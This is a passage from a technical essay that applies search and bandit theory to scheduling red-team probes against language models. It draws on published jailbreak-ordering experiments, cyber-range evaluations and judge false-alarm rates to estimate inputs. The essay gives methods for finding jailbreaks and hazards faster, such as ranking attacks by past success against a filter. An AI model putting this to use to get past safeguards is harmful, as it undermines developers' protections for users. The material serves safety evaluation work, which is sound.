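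E therefore comes before Y. G follows E, then H if G works, then F. Without F, the tree would yield only 9.6 points per hour, so Y would come first.

For the first step, suppose an optimal plan sometimes delays the top-ranked probe when it is available. At some point the plan must then run another probe just before it. Swapping the two can't lengthen the search, because the top-ranked probe offers at least as much per hour, so the testers can remove such delays one at a time. The second step also requires that only one probe can open the top-ranked one, because if two could, the testers wouldn't know which to credit.

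The number of steps in the algorithm of Denardo and colleagues grows with the square of the number of activities. In the broader model it can grow exponentially, because the algorithm may have to track so many combinations of newly opened stages. In both models, the index of a probe depends only on that probe and the probes that require its success. A team that adds a new family of attacks therefore doesn't need to recompute its existing indices.

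### Branching bandits

This line of work began with *Branching bandit processes* (Weiss, 1988). In Weiss's model, pulling a slot machine's arm takes some time, gives a reward and produces a random set of new arms. A successful entry that opens three new tests corresponds to an arm that produces three new arms. Weiss proved that a fixed order of priority among the types of arm earns the greatest total reward when later rewards count for less.

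Scully and Terenin know of no proof for branching bandits that is as general as their theorem for plain chains. Weiss's proof, for example, requires each chain to have finitely many states. A team with a short list of tests can meet this condition if it limits the number of attempts at an entrance of unknown difficulty. Without a limit, the chain would have infinitely many states, because each further failure adds a new one.

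Discounting also doesn't suit a team well if it wants the shortest average search. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora (1993) gave the first rigorous analysis without discounting in *Conservation laws, extended polymatroids and multi-armed bandit problems*. They also point out that an arm's index can depend on the whole system in branching bandits generally, so it is because of the forest structure that each tree can be calculated separately.

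In *Branching bandits*, Keller and Oldale (2003) studied how to search for the best outcome among many multi-stage projects. The payoffs of different actions are correlated because the projects branch, but a simple threshold rule is still optimal. In the tree above, F and H are correlated because neither can be run if E fails. The rule still works because the testers see the result of E before they choose between the probes it opens.

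### Looking for the most serious hazard

A team may want to find the most serious hazard it can, not just the first. Economists call this the *Pandora's box problem*, which Weitzman solved in 1979. Each box has a cost and a random prize, and the searcher opens as many as seem worthwhile but keeps only the best prize. In red-teaming, a box is a probe and the prize is the seriousness of what the probe finds, measured on the same scale as the cost of testing.

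Scully and Terenin give an example in which the searcher already has a prize of 10 and can open two boxes, each at a cost of 1. The first contains 14 half the time, the second contains 18 one time in five, and otherwise they are empty. Starting with the second box is better, yielding 11.4 on average after costs, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first. This is true even though opening only the first box gains 1 on average after its cost, while opening only the second gains 0.6. Half the time, a searcher who starts with the first box finds the 14, and the small chance of 18 is then no longer worth the cost of opening the second.

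Weitzman's index, the *reservation value*, is the prize in hand, z, at which opening a box would just break even. The first box has a reservation value of 12, where the expected gain from opening it, (14 − z)/2, equals the cost of 1. The second has a reservation value of 13, where (18 − z)/5 equals 1. The optimal rule is to open the remaining box with the highest reservation value, and to stop when the prize in hand is higher than every remaining reservation value.

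*Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule to boxes arranged in a tree, where opening a box gives access to those behind it, whatever the box contains.

- The first costs 1 and is always empty.
- The second costs 1 and contains 10 half the time, so its reservation value is 8.
- The third costs 2 and contains 12 a quarter of the time, so its reservation value is 4.

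The first box would be worthless alone. With the second behind it, the searcher pays 2 for a half chance of a prize of 10, which breaks even for a searcher who already has a prize of 6. The second box's own threshold is 8, which is higher than 6, so anyone willing to open the first box will go on to the second, and the two behave like a single *macrobox* with a threshold of 6. The third box stays separate. It can't raise the threshold of the first, because a searcher who already has a prize of 6 would never open it.

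On a tree, the method works back from the ends of the branches. Where branches meet, it merges them into one line in descending order of threshold, then calculates the threshold of the box that leads to them. Boodaghians and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is optimal and that the searcher can fix the order in advance, so only the stopping point depends on what the opened boxes contain.

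Their gates are examination gates. For a chain of success gates, a team can use a result by Kleinberg and colleagues, which *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes. In this model, the searcher inspects a box in stages and learns more about the prize at each one, and every stage has its own reservation value. A failed entry corresponds to a first stage that shows the box is empty.

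### Tests that need two successes, or either of two

Suppose testers can run probe Z only after stealing a password (A) and bypassing a network filter (B). A and B each take an hour and work half the time, and Z then takes an hour and finds a hazard with probability 0.9. If B has already worked, attempting A and then running Z if A works gives a 0.45 chance of finding a hazard in an expected 1.5 hours, or 30 percentage points per hour. If B has failed, A is worthless. If the testers haven't tried B, the whole sequence of A, B and Z yields 12.9 points per hour. A therefore has no index of its own, and the folding method fails because either A or B could be the step that opens Z.

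This is easy to fix if A and B open nothing else. The testers can treat the three probes as one branch and start with whichever of A and B has the higher chance of failure per hour, because a failure lets them skip the rest of the branch. If A works 80% of the time and B 30%, and each takes an hour, finding out whether both work takes 1.3 hours on average if they try B first and 1.8 if they try A first.

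When either success is enough, the testers can go back to the usual ranking by chance of success per hour.

Scheduling becomes harder when such stages also open other tests. Boodaghians and colleagues proved that if opening any one of several boxes makes another available, finding even a 0.9997-approximate policy is NP-hard. Such a policy has a net value of at least 99.97% of any other policy's expected prize, minus that other policy's full expected cost. In their proof, each point on a network is a box that costs 1 to open and contains nothing. Each line is a free box with a small chance of a large prize, and it becomes available once the searcher has opened the point at either end. Keeping the search cost low then requires finding a small set of points that touches every line, which is hard even to approximate. A red team would face the same problem if it had costly set-ups and quick tests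 that each needed any one of two set-ups. The result also applies when a test opens only if an earlier one succeeds, because an attempt that always succeeds is a special case.

The figure rules out a fast method that guarantees 99.97% on every list, but it does not rule out one that guarantees 99%. Brute force also works for short lists. If each probe is untried, successful or failed, 12 entangled probes have at most 531,441 combinations of states, which a computer can work through easily. With 20 probes, the maximum is about 3.5 billion. For longer lists, the paper shows that some set of boxes, fixed in advance, is worth at least half the best policy's expected prize minus that policy's expected cost, but finding this set may be hard.

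A choice of methods causes a similar problem. Suppose that an attack alerts the defenders, so the testers get only one attempt. A quick version takes an hour and finds a hazard with probability 0.2, while a thorough version takes three hours and finds one with probability 0.45. The quick version has the higher probability of discovery per hour, at 0.20 compared with 0.15. But if this is the last test on the list and a discovery is worth 20 hours of work, the quick version has a net value of 3 hours and the thorough one 6. The better method depends on what else the testers could do afterwards, which a single index for the branch can't capture. Scully and Terenin describe recent approximations that commit to one way of choosing within each branch and then use the ordinary index. These approximations guarantee a fixed share of the best possible value when every branch meets a condition that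 the team can check one branch at a time.

### Lessons that carry over from one branch to another

The index theorem assumes that a result in one branch gives no information about the others. In red-teaming this is often false, because the same safety training may block attacks in several branches.

Suppose that exactly one of two four-hour attacks works on a model, each with equal probability, and that a one-hour probe would reveal which. The probe can't expose the hazard, so on its own it has an index of zero. A team that follows the indices tries the attacks one after the other and takes 4 + 0.5×4 = 6 hours on average. Running the probe first and then the attack it identifies takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours.

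The team can still use indices if it updates the odds in every branch after each result. Scully and Terenin explain that this takes account of past correlations but ignores future ones. The testers use what they have learned, but they never run a probe because it would teach them about another branch. Even so, a policy of this kind matched or beat most of the other policies tested in benchmarks of a related problem, finding the maximum of an unknown function that takes substantial resources to evaluate.

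The best evidence on correlated branches comes from oil exploration. In *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, Brown and Smith (2013) planned the drilling of 25 sites in the North Sea. Oil or gas forms in deep "kitchens" and may migrate through rock structures to the sites, so a dry well makes oil or gas less likely at neighbouring sites. The company can't drill the kitchens. Each site can be undrilled, dry, known to hold oil, or known to hold gas, which makes about 10^15 combinations, far too many for an exact solution.

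Brown and Smith grouped the sites into clusters. Their drilling policies account for what one well reveals about others in its cluster, but value each cluster as if it were independent of the rest. To judge these policies, they calculated an upper limit on any policy's performance by assuming that the team working on each cluster already knew the results from all the others. With suitable clusters, the policies came close to this limit, so they were nearly optimal.

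Like a kitchen, safety training is a hidden common cause that testers can observe only through its effects. A red team could cluster attacks that probably meet the same safeguard, solve each cluster exactly and rank the clusters by index. The largest cluster in the North Sea study had nine sites and 262,144 possible states, so the clusters don't have to be tiny. But Brown and Smith had a detailed probability model that other researchers had built with experts from the oil company Statoil, and their result is for one oil field. A red team with only a vague idea of which attacks share a safeguard can't count on doing as well.

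No general guarantee will fill this gap. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the correlations can take any form and the searcher must learn them from samples, getting close to the best adaptive policy can require an exponential number of samples. But when the goal is to keep the sum of search costs and the final price low, a fast method can find an order, fixed in advance, whose expected total is within a constant factor of the best fixed order's.

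### A deadline

The Gittins index is also based on the assumption that the testers have time to finish what they start. With four hours left, a team that follows the index begins with X1. If X1 succeeds, the team starts X2 but runs out of time. If X1 fails, the team runs Y, which has a 20% chance of discovery. The overall chance is therefore 10%, compared with 20% if the team runs Y straight away. With five hours left, following the index is again the better choice, because starting with X gives a 50% chance of discovery and starting with Y gives 20%.

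For a short list, a computer can find the best plan by working backwards from the deadline. Running X1 with five hours left leaves four hours. Either X2 is then open, and the best chance is 80%, or the entrance is closed, and the best chance is the 20% from Y. The average is 50%, which the computer compares with the best chance from starting with a different test. With many branches, there are too many situations to list, because the computer has to track the state of every branch as well as the time.

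Boodaghians and colleagues avoid this on trees by going through the boxes in a fixed order. The searcher can open each box, skip it and everything behind it, or stop. The method tracks only the position, the best prize so far and the remaining budget. The policy is worth at least half the expected prize of any other policy, minus that other policy's expected cost. The proof first shows that some fixed set of boxes meets this bound, then that the policy does at least as well as every fixed set.

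That guarantee applies to examination gates. A team can adapt the calculation to success gates by averaging over success and failure at each entry, but the proof doesn't cover this version. The team also loses the option to leave a branch and return to it later, as the testers with the ordinary user's account did when they ran Y before X2.

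## Estimating the rule's inputs for language models

The schedules so far have used invented numbers. To schedule tests of a real model, a team needs a prior and a detection function for each place, a pass rate for each success gate and a cost for each probe. It can log the costs as it works. The other numbers depend on the model, its defences and the testers, and are harder to get.

### Past success as a prior

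*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* comes closest to a trial of priors on real models. Its library contains 30 fixed attacks. For each harmful request in a benchmark, a scheduler puts the attacks in order, and the tester works down the list until one succeeds or five have failed. The paper compares four ways of choosing the order:

- by each attack's success rate on a separate set of 50 requests;
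- by the advice of a language model, which sees those rates along with descriptions of the attacks, the target and the request;
- by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible success rate for each attack at random, given the results so far, and ranks the attacks by these draws;
- by a combination of the language model's advice and the results so far.

The table gives the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within five attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last column gives this share for the same model behind LlamaGuard, a filter that screens text for harmful content.

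| Order chosen by | With past rates | Without past rates | With past rates, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rate | 77% | 19% (random order) | 19% |
| Language model's advice | 79% | 55% | 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 64% | 25.4% |
| Advice and results so far | 79.8% | 61% | 34.6% |

Order matters, since the same 30 attacks succeeded four times as often in a good order as in a random one. When past rates were available, the language model's advice added only two percentage points. Choosing the order took about 11,900 tokens per request, compared with about 3,400 to run the attacks. Caching covered roughly 90% of the tokens the model read, which makes them cheaper, but a team with good records could reasonably do without the advice. A team with no records has more to gain from it, or from Thompson sampling, which reached 64% by learning from earlier requests.

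A past success rate is the prior probability that a weakness exists multiplied by the chance that one attempt exposes it. The value of a first probe is this product divided by the probe's cost, so the team can schedule first attempts without estimating the two probabilities separately. It would need separate estimates to value a second attempt with the same attack, but here each attack gets only one attempt per request. None of the four methods divides by cost, so they would rank a slow attack with a 30% success rate ahead of a quick one with 25%.

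The last column shows how quickly records go out of date. With the filter in place, the attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and the one previously in seventh place became the most successful. The paper reports results for a random order only against the undefended model, so we can't tell whether the old ranking was still better than a random one. Using results as they came in helped, but no method got above 35%.

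New models cause the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also checks new models against the jailbreaks that earlier testing found. The developer has therefore probably trained against an attack with an excellent record, and that attack's past success rate may overestimate its current one by more than the average attack's does.

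Success rates also depend on the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target, and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The paper uses the capability gap to predict success against a given target. A team could use such a prediction to adjust old success rates for a new model, though it would still have to guess which attacks' rates will fall the most.

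### Two experiments without gates

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studies an airline's customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. It replays 824 recorded trials from 70 scenarios in whatever order a policy chooses. Each scenario has an impact score, from 1 for a read-only enquiry to 5 for an irreversible action, and the policy earns that score whenever a trial of that scenario fails.

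With only 50 trials, the best policy earned 86.1% of what an oracle that knew every result in advance could have earned, while spreading the trials evenly earned 24.9%. The best policy combined Thompson sampling with a statistical model that predicts failures from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a payment. Most of the gain didn't require either component, since a simple rule that usually picks the scenario with the highest impact times observed failure rate earned 82.1%. The scenario features gave a detectable advantage only up to 100 trials, after which the agent's own results were informative enough.

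These figures overstate what a red team would gain, because they count every repeated failure of the same scenario. The best policy averaged 215 points from 50 trials, and no trial is worth more than 5, so on average at least 43 of its trials were failures. Nine high-impact scenarios that failed every time would have been enough for a perfect score. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that a policy can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure.

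Neither experiment has gates. All 30 attacks and all 70 scenarios are available from the start, so the myopic rule needs no correction. The results support using past rates and updating them, but they don't test whether the density rule or the Gittins index would find hazards sooner on a real model.

Researchers could test the density rule with little effort by replaying recorded trials. They would lock some scenarios until the team has run certain others, then compare the density rule with the myopic one. Testing success gates would probably require new trials, because what an agent does at a later stage may depend on how it got there.

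### How much a wrong prior costs

Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, works through a case in which the damage from a wrong prior is easy to calculate. A target is in one of two equally searchable places, with the exponential detection function. If the searcher gives probability p to the place where the target really is and has T hours, the optimal plan spends

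½[T + ln(p/(1 − p))]

hours there, as long as T is large enough for both places to get some time. The true chance of detection is then

1 − e^(−T/2) × √((1 − p)/p).

With two hours, this gives the following results.

| Prior for the right place | Hours spent there | True chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.69 | 81.6% |
| 67% | 1.35 | 74.0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 63.2% |
| 33% | 0.65 | 48.0% |
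| 20% | 0.31 | 26.4% |

A searcher with an 80–20 prior expects to succeed 70.6% of the time. If the target is in the place assigned 20%, the true chance is 26.4%, and the searcher cannot tell this from the calculation.

Hong's general proof constructs a plan that would have done better at every moment by moving probability towards the target's true location. Searchers don't know that location in advance, so the proof doesn't help them choose a prior.

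Errors in the prior matter less in the formula for hours, because the prior enters it through a logarithm. Doubling the odds on one place moves only about 21 minutes of a two-hour search. If the evidence favours neither place, a team that uses 80–20 has an average chance of success of 54.0%, which is 9 points less than with an even split. A team that uses two to one loses only 2 points. But if 80–20 is justified, an even split loses 7 points. I would keep priors fairly close together when they rest on judgement alone, and let them differ more when they rest on recent results from the same model.

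Leaving a place out is much worse. If the target lies outside the area the searcher marked as possible, the searcher spends no effort there and the true chance of finding it is zero. Hong gives the early search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 as an example. A red team makes the same mistake when its library lacks the only kind of attack that would trigger a hazard, and better weights for the attacks already in the library can't correct it.

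### An average rate hides the hard cases

A detection function is harder to estimate than a prior. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reports that inferring test sensitivity from real evaluations is challenging, and notes that evaluations of scheming typically combine results from different versions of a task. Even if the combined rate is an accurate average, the detection curve it gives can be badly wrong.

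Suppose that half the places a team might test yield to 50% of attempts, if they hold a hazard at all, and the other half yield to 1%. The team can't tell in advance which sort it is dealing with. The average rate is 25.5%. If every attempt really had that chance, the probability of missing a hazard ten times in a row would be 0.745¹⁰, or about 5%. The correct figure is

½ × 0.5¹⁰ + ½ × 0.99¹⁰ = 45%.

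| Failed attempts so far | Hazard still missed, mixed places | Hazard still missed, single average rate | Chance that the next attempt works, mixed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 22.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 30.3% | under 0.1% | 1.0% |

All these figures assume a hazard is present. Easy cases succeed within a few attempts, so a place where ten attempts have failed is almost certainly a hard case. The single rate would still give the next attempt a 25.5% chance of success, which is too high by a factor of about 24.

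This makes the team stay too long at first in a place of uncertain difficulty and later undervalue further attempts there. Suppose A is such a place, B has the same prior and a known rate of 10% per attempt, and every attempt costs the same. The team would make four attempts in A before trying B if it used the average rate, but only two if it used the correct values. After 14 failures in A, however, the average rate makes another attempt there look less valuable than it is.

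Real models behave like the mixed case. When a model attempts a set of tasks many times, its average success rate often follows a power law. The negative logarithm of the rate is roughly ak^(−b) after k attempts, where a and b are constants, and for large k this is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using results for 128 mathematics problems and for 159 harmful prompts put to leading AI systems. On each individual problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as Koopman's function predicts. The power law appears only in the average, because a small share of very hard cases keeps failing long after the others have succeeded.

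They also prove that, under mild conditions, such a power law arises only if the distribution of success rates across tasks also follows a power law near zero. The simplest example is the tester in the last section who regarded every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that k attempts all fail is then 1/(k + 1), so b is 1. Ten attempts would have a 9% chance of missing the hazard, compared with 0.1% if the success rate were fixed at 50%.

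Progress is slower with a smaller b. If b is 0.5, halving the share that remains takes four times as many attempts, and after 100 failures the next attempt has only about a 0.5% chance of success. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, is an exception to this pattern. Attacks succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no highly resistant prompts left to produce a power law, and the average failure rate fell faster than a power law would.

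Most of Koopman's rule still holds when difficulty is mixed. If r is the unknown success rate in a place with prior p, the value of the k-th attempt there is p times the average of r(1 − r)^(k−1), divided by the attempt's cost. This value can't rise as k grows, so returns still fall. The equal-rate condition still identifies the best division of effort, and when effort is divisible, a single plan is best at every budget. Each place also has an index based on its own data, provided that its difficulty is independent of the difficulty of other places.

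The overlook probability is no longer constant, so the team can't multiply by the same factor after each failure and needs the whole curve. The missed probabilities also no longer level out across the places searched, as they did when the places were equally easy to search and the function was exponential.

To estimate the curve, a team should count attempts and successes for each task instead of recording one overall rate. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to such counts and use it to predict results with more attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting the average curve directly. A task usually records no successes if its success rate is well below one divided by the number of attempts, so the method uses the share of tasks with no successes to fit the lower end of the distribution. Its estimates for the hardest tasks are therefore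 extrapolations.

Zero successes may also mean there is no hazard to find. This ambiguity matters little for scheduling, because an attempt's value depends on its overall chance of success, which a team can estimate from similar tasks without knowing why some attempts failed.

Counts from one model may not describe the next. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that changing either the agent or the mix of tasks can change the distribution of success rates. It also separates the spread of success rates across tasks from uncertainty about a single task's rate. A task with 5 successes in 10 attempts and another with 500 in 1,000 have the same observed success rate, but the team can estimate the second task's true rate much more precisely.

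### Pass rates for stages

With a success gate, the team needs to estimate the chance of passing each stage, including stages the model rarely reaches. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed the *milestone method* for this. They divided a task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplied the pass rates.

Testing each milestone separately can save many runs. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs on average. A team that makes 400 complete runs has a 96% chance of seeing no successes. If it makes 100 attempts at each milestone instead, it can roughly estimate the overall rate, typically to within about 60%.

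In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that an agent could complete often enough for a direct comparison. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent answered every milestone correctly and in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

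This is probably because agents found other routes. Multiplying pass rates gives the chance of success along one prescribed path, but an agent can also succeed by skipping a milestone or solving the steps in another order. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, so the bias could well be larger for open-ended work such as fixing a large program.

Phuong and colleagues also described a method for tasks that the agent fails even with milestones. A human expert chooses among the agent's proposed next steps, and the more the expert helps, the lower the estimate. Even if the expert always accepts the agent's most likely proposal, the formula halves the estimated chance of success at every step, so ten steps give 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and were only weakly related to the true rates.

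If the estimated pass rates are too low, the Gittins index also ranks deep branches too low, but a moderate error may lengthen the search only slightly. In the two-stage attack from the last section, the one-hour entry attempt should come before the unrelated two-hour test if it works more than a quarter of the time. Suppose it really works 40% of the time and the milestone estimate is 20%. The team would choose the wrong order, which would lengthen the average search by only seven minutes, from 3.96 to 4.08 hours. But errors multiply along a chain. If each of five estimated pass rates is a fifth too low, their product is about a third of the true value.

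Another assumption is that the stages are independent once the agent reaches them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme counterexample in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds or fails. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, each of two milestones has a 10% pass rate in separate tests. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the agent completes both milestones 10% of the time. Later tests capture some of this dependence if they start from states that the agent reached by itself, as Højmark and colleagues' tests did, but not if they start from a human-written solution.

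Differences in skill among human testers create the same dependence. Anthropic's public test of February 2025 had successive levels. In a contest of this kind, if only people who pass one level go on to the next, the pass rates depend on who remains as well as on how hard each level is. Suppose 20 experts and 80 beginners enter, and each expert has an 80% chance of passing any level, while each beginner has a 10% chance. On average, 24 of the 100 pass the first level. At the second, 57% of those who remain pass, although it is no easier, because most of the beginners have gone. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct chance, 13.6%, that a random entrant passes both levels. An expert's chance is 64%, so a professional team shouldn't use the public's pass rates in its own schedule.

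### When nobody passes a stage

If an agent fails every attempt at a stage, the team has only an upper limit on the pass rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examine a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If the pass rate were 8.8% at every milestone, the chance of 40 failures in 40 attempts would be 1 in 40. The chance of passing all four milestones in a single run would then be about 1 in 16,600.

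The implications for a longer campaign depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completion is at most 1% in a campaign of up to 169 attempts at single milestones. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10.

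The difference is much larger for long campaigns. To certify a completion chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at the same confidence level, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures reset progress and 16 million if they don't. A red team should therefore find out whether failures reset progress before deciding how many tests to run at each stage. The most efficient plan for certifying a very small risk divides nearly all the tests almost equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent would rarely complete within its budget, and assigns almost none to stretches that it would nearly always complete.

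These guarantees require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher in real use than in the prepared test. The tests can't establish this, and the alternative routes in Højmark and colleagues' experiment are a reason to doubt it. The calculation also leaves out the work of preparing the starting states, which could be considerable for, say, a simulated company network.

### From one model to the next

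Pass rates on network ranges can change a lot between versions of a model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for an earlier version. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

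In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an unrelated infrastructure fault. A team that had carried over GPT-5.6 Sol's results to the newer models would have wrongly put everything behind that gate at the end of its schedule.

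Long chains make such jumps easier. If 32 steps were equally hard and independent, without retries, an agent would need to pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 in 10. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, which a tester might barely notice on separate tasks, would double the completion rate.

Skills don't all improve at the same rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a sharp rise in overall cyber capability but almost none in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A team therefore can't update its old pass rates by multiplying them all by the same factor.

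Fresh runs are the obvious remedy, but they are slow. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a time that makes hundreds of repetitions unattractive. Small numbers of runs leave wide margins. With 6 successes in 10, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%, and with 3 in 10 it is 7% to 65%. The true rates for the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be closer than their results suggest. Twelve successes out of twelve are more informative, since they rule out rates below about 78% with 95% confidence. A few runs are often enough to show that a gate is nearly always open, but not to rank two branches with similar indices.

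Pass rates also depend on the conditions of the test. AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so its figures describe what the models can do without them. The figures suit a team that is testing behind the safeguards, but they would be far too high as estimates of the chance of getting through the public product. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing budget also changes its measured capability. A stage's cost and pass rate should therefore come from runs with the same limit. Combining the pass rate from high-limit runs with the cost of low-limit runs would make the branch look better than it would in any real test.

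### False discoveries

All these rates depend on deciding which attempts succeeded, and large test programmes often leave that decision to another language model. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) rejected an automatic judge because its false alarms would have misdirected their planner. The judge caught 98.8% of harmful outputs, but only 62.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful.

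False alarms do the most damage where real successes are rare. If a judge catches a share s of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, a place with a true success rate r has a measured rate of

rs + (1 − r)f.

Suppose the judge catches every successful attempt but also flags 2% of failed attempts as successes. A place with a true rate of 0.5% then has a measured rate of about 2.5%, and four out of five of its flagged attempts are false positives. A place with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of about 4%, so it looks only 1.6 times as productive as the first place when it is really four times as productive. Even a place with no hazard has a measured rate of 2%, which doesn't fall as the team makes more attempts. A scheduler that uses these measured rates will keep assigning attempts there long after the returns elsewhere have run out.

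If the team knows s and f, it can correct the average by calculating (measured rate − f)/(s − f). People have to estimate s and f by checking a sample of the judge's decisions, including some outputs it passed as harmless. The correction works poorly when r is much smaller than f, because a small error in f then changes the result greatly.

Checking every flagged output is safer, but the schedule should include the time it takes. If an attempt takes one minute and a person needs 30 minutes to check a flagged result, a 2% false-alarm rate adds 36 seconds to the average attempt, which lowers each probe's value per minute by more than a third. Checking is most worthwhile at a success gate, where a false success leads the team to spend hours on tests it can't actually run, and before the team ends the search in the belief that it has found the hazard.

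A judge that misses successful attempts causes a less visible error. If an attempt exposes a hazard half the time and the judge detects three-quarters of the exposures, the overlook probability rises from 50% to 62.5%. More attempts can compensate if the judge's misses are random. If the judge always misses the same sort of harmful output, repeating the attempt doesn't help, and the team will keep recording failed attempts even though the model is producing harmful output.

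## Several hazards, and what an unsuccessful search shows

Most of the schedules so far end with the first discovery. If a model may have several hazards, the best schedule depends on the team's goal:

- to find at least one hazard, for instance to show that a model isn't ready for release;
- to find as many as possible in the time available;
- to find the most severe one;
- to find all of them.

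### Counting hazards and weighing them

Finding as many hazards as possible is the easiest goal to schedule for. If each probe looks for a different hazard, the expected number found is the sum of the probes' chances of success, even when the hazards are correlated. The team runs every probe regardless of what it finds, so the total time is the sum of their hours. For schedules written in advance, ranking by pᵢ/cᵢ therefore still works for ungated probes, and the density rule still works behind examination gates. If the hazards are correlated, a team that replans after each result may do better.

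To include severity in the same rule, the team ranks by pᵢvᵢ/cᵢ, where vᵢ is the severity of hazard i, much as the airline experiment weighted failures by impact. Suppose that each of the six probes from the earlier example looks for a different hazard, and that B2's hazard is ten times as severe as the others. B1 and B2 together are then worth 8 + 80 = 88 weighted points in five hours, or 17.6 per hour, which puts them ahead of the A probes at 10.5. The order changes once B2's hazard is about 5.6 times as severe as the others, so the team only has to agree on whether its relative severity is above or below that figure.

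A severity-weighted total treats ten minor leaks as equal to one hazard ten times as severe. A team that wants to find only the worst hazard should use the reservation values from Pandora's box instead. *Sequential Search for an Unknown Number of Objects of Nonuniform Size* assumes that the chance of discovering an object is proportional to its size, so searchers tend to find large objects early. A red team can't rely on this, because a severe hazard may take a rare sequence of events to trigger.

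### Finding one of several

If each place may hold a hazard independently of the others, Kadane and Simon's version of the density rule finds a hazard soonest. A ratio rule can fail when the number of hazards is known, even without gates.

Suppose a model has exactly two hazards. Each is in X with probability 50%, in Y with 25% and in Z with 25%, independently of the other. Testing X takes 17 hours, testing Y or Z takes 10 hours each, and the tests never miss a hazard. Testing X first has a 75% chance of finding at least one hazard, or 4.41 percentage points per hour, while testing Y first has a 43.75% chance, or 4.38 points per hour. The myopic rule therefore starts with X and takes 20.1 hours on average to find the first hazard, but the order Y, Z, X takes 19.9 hours.

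The exchange argument fails here because a probe's chance of making the first discovery depends on which probes ran before it. Y has a 43.75% chance if it runs first but 18.75% if it follows X. With a single hazard, Y would have a 25% chance in either position.

Smith and Kimeldorf (1975), in *Discrete Sequential Search for One of Many Objects*, proved that a simple rule is optimal for all costs and detection chances only if the number of objects has a *positive-Poisson* distribution. This is the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events, with zero ruled out. If the number is Poisson, the counts in different places are independent, so learning that one place is empty doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

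*Continuous and discrete search for one of many objects* (Assaf and Zamir, 1987) showed that when effort is divisible, the usual rule is optimal for any random number of objects, though with separate looks it can fail even for two boxes. The divisible case is easy to explain if the hazards are placed independently, with the same probabilities. If the search so far has missed any given hazard with probability m, it has missed all N hazards with probability m^N, which falls whenever m falls. Koopman's plan makes m as small as possible at every moment, so it is best whatever N is. The same argument covers separate probes that all take equally long, so a team whose probes are about the same length doesn't need to know how many hazards there are.

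Scheduling the tests does require knowing how the hazards are spread. Assaf and Zamir (1985) report in *Optimal Sequential Search* that when there are several objects, even very slight uncertainty about the placement probabilities can greatly change the optimal strategy.

### Finding all of them

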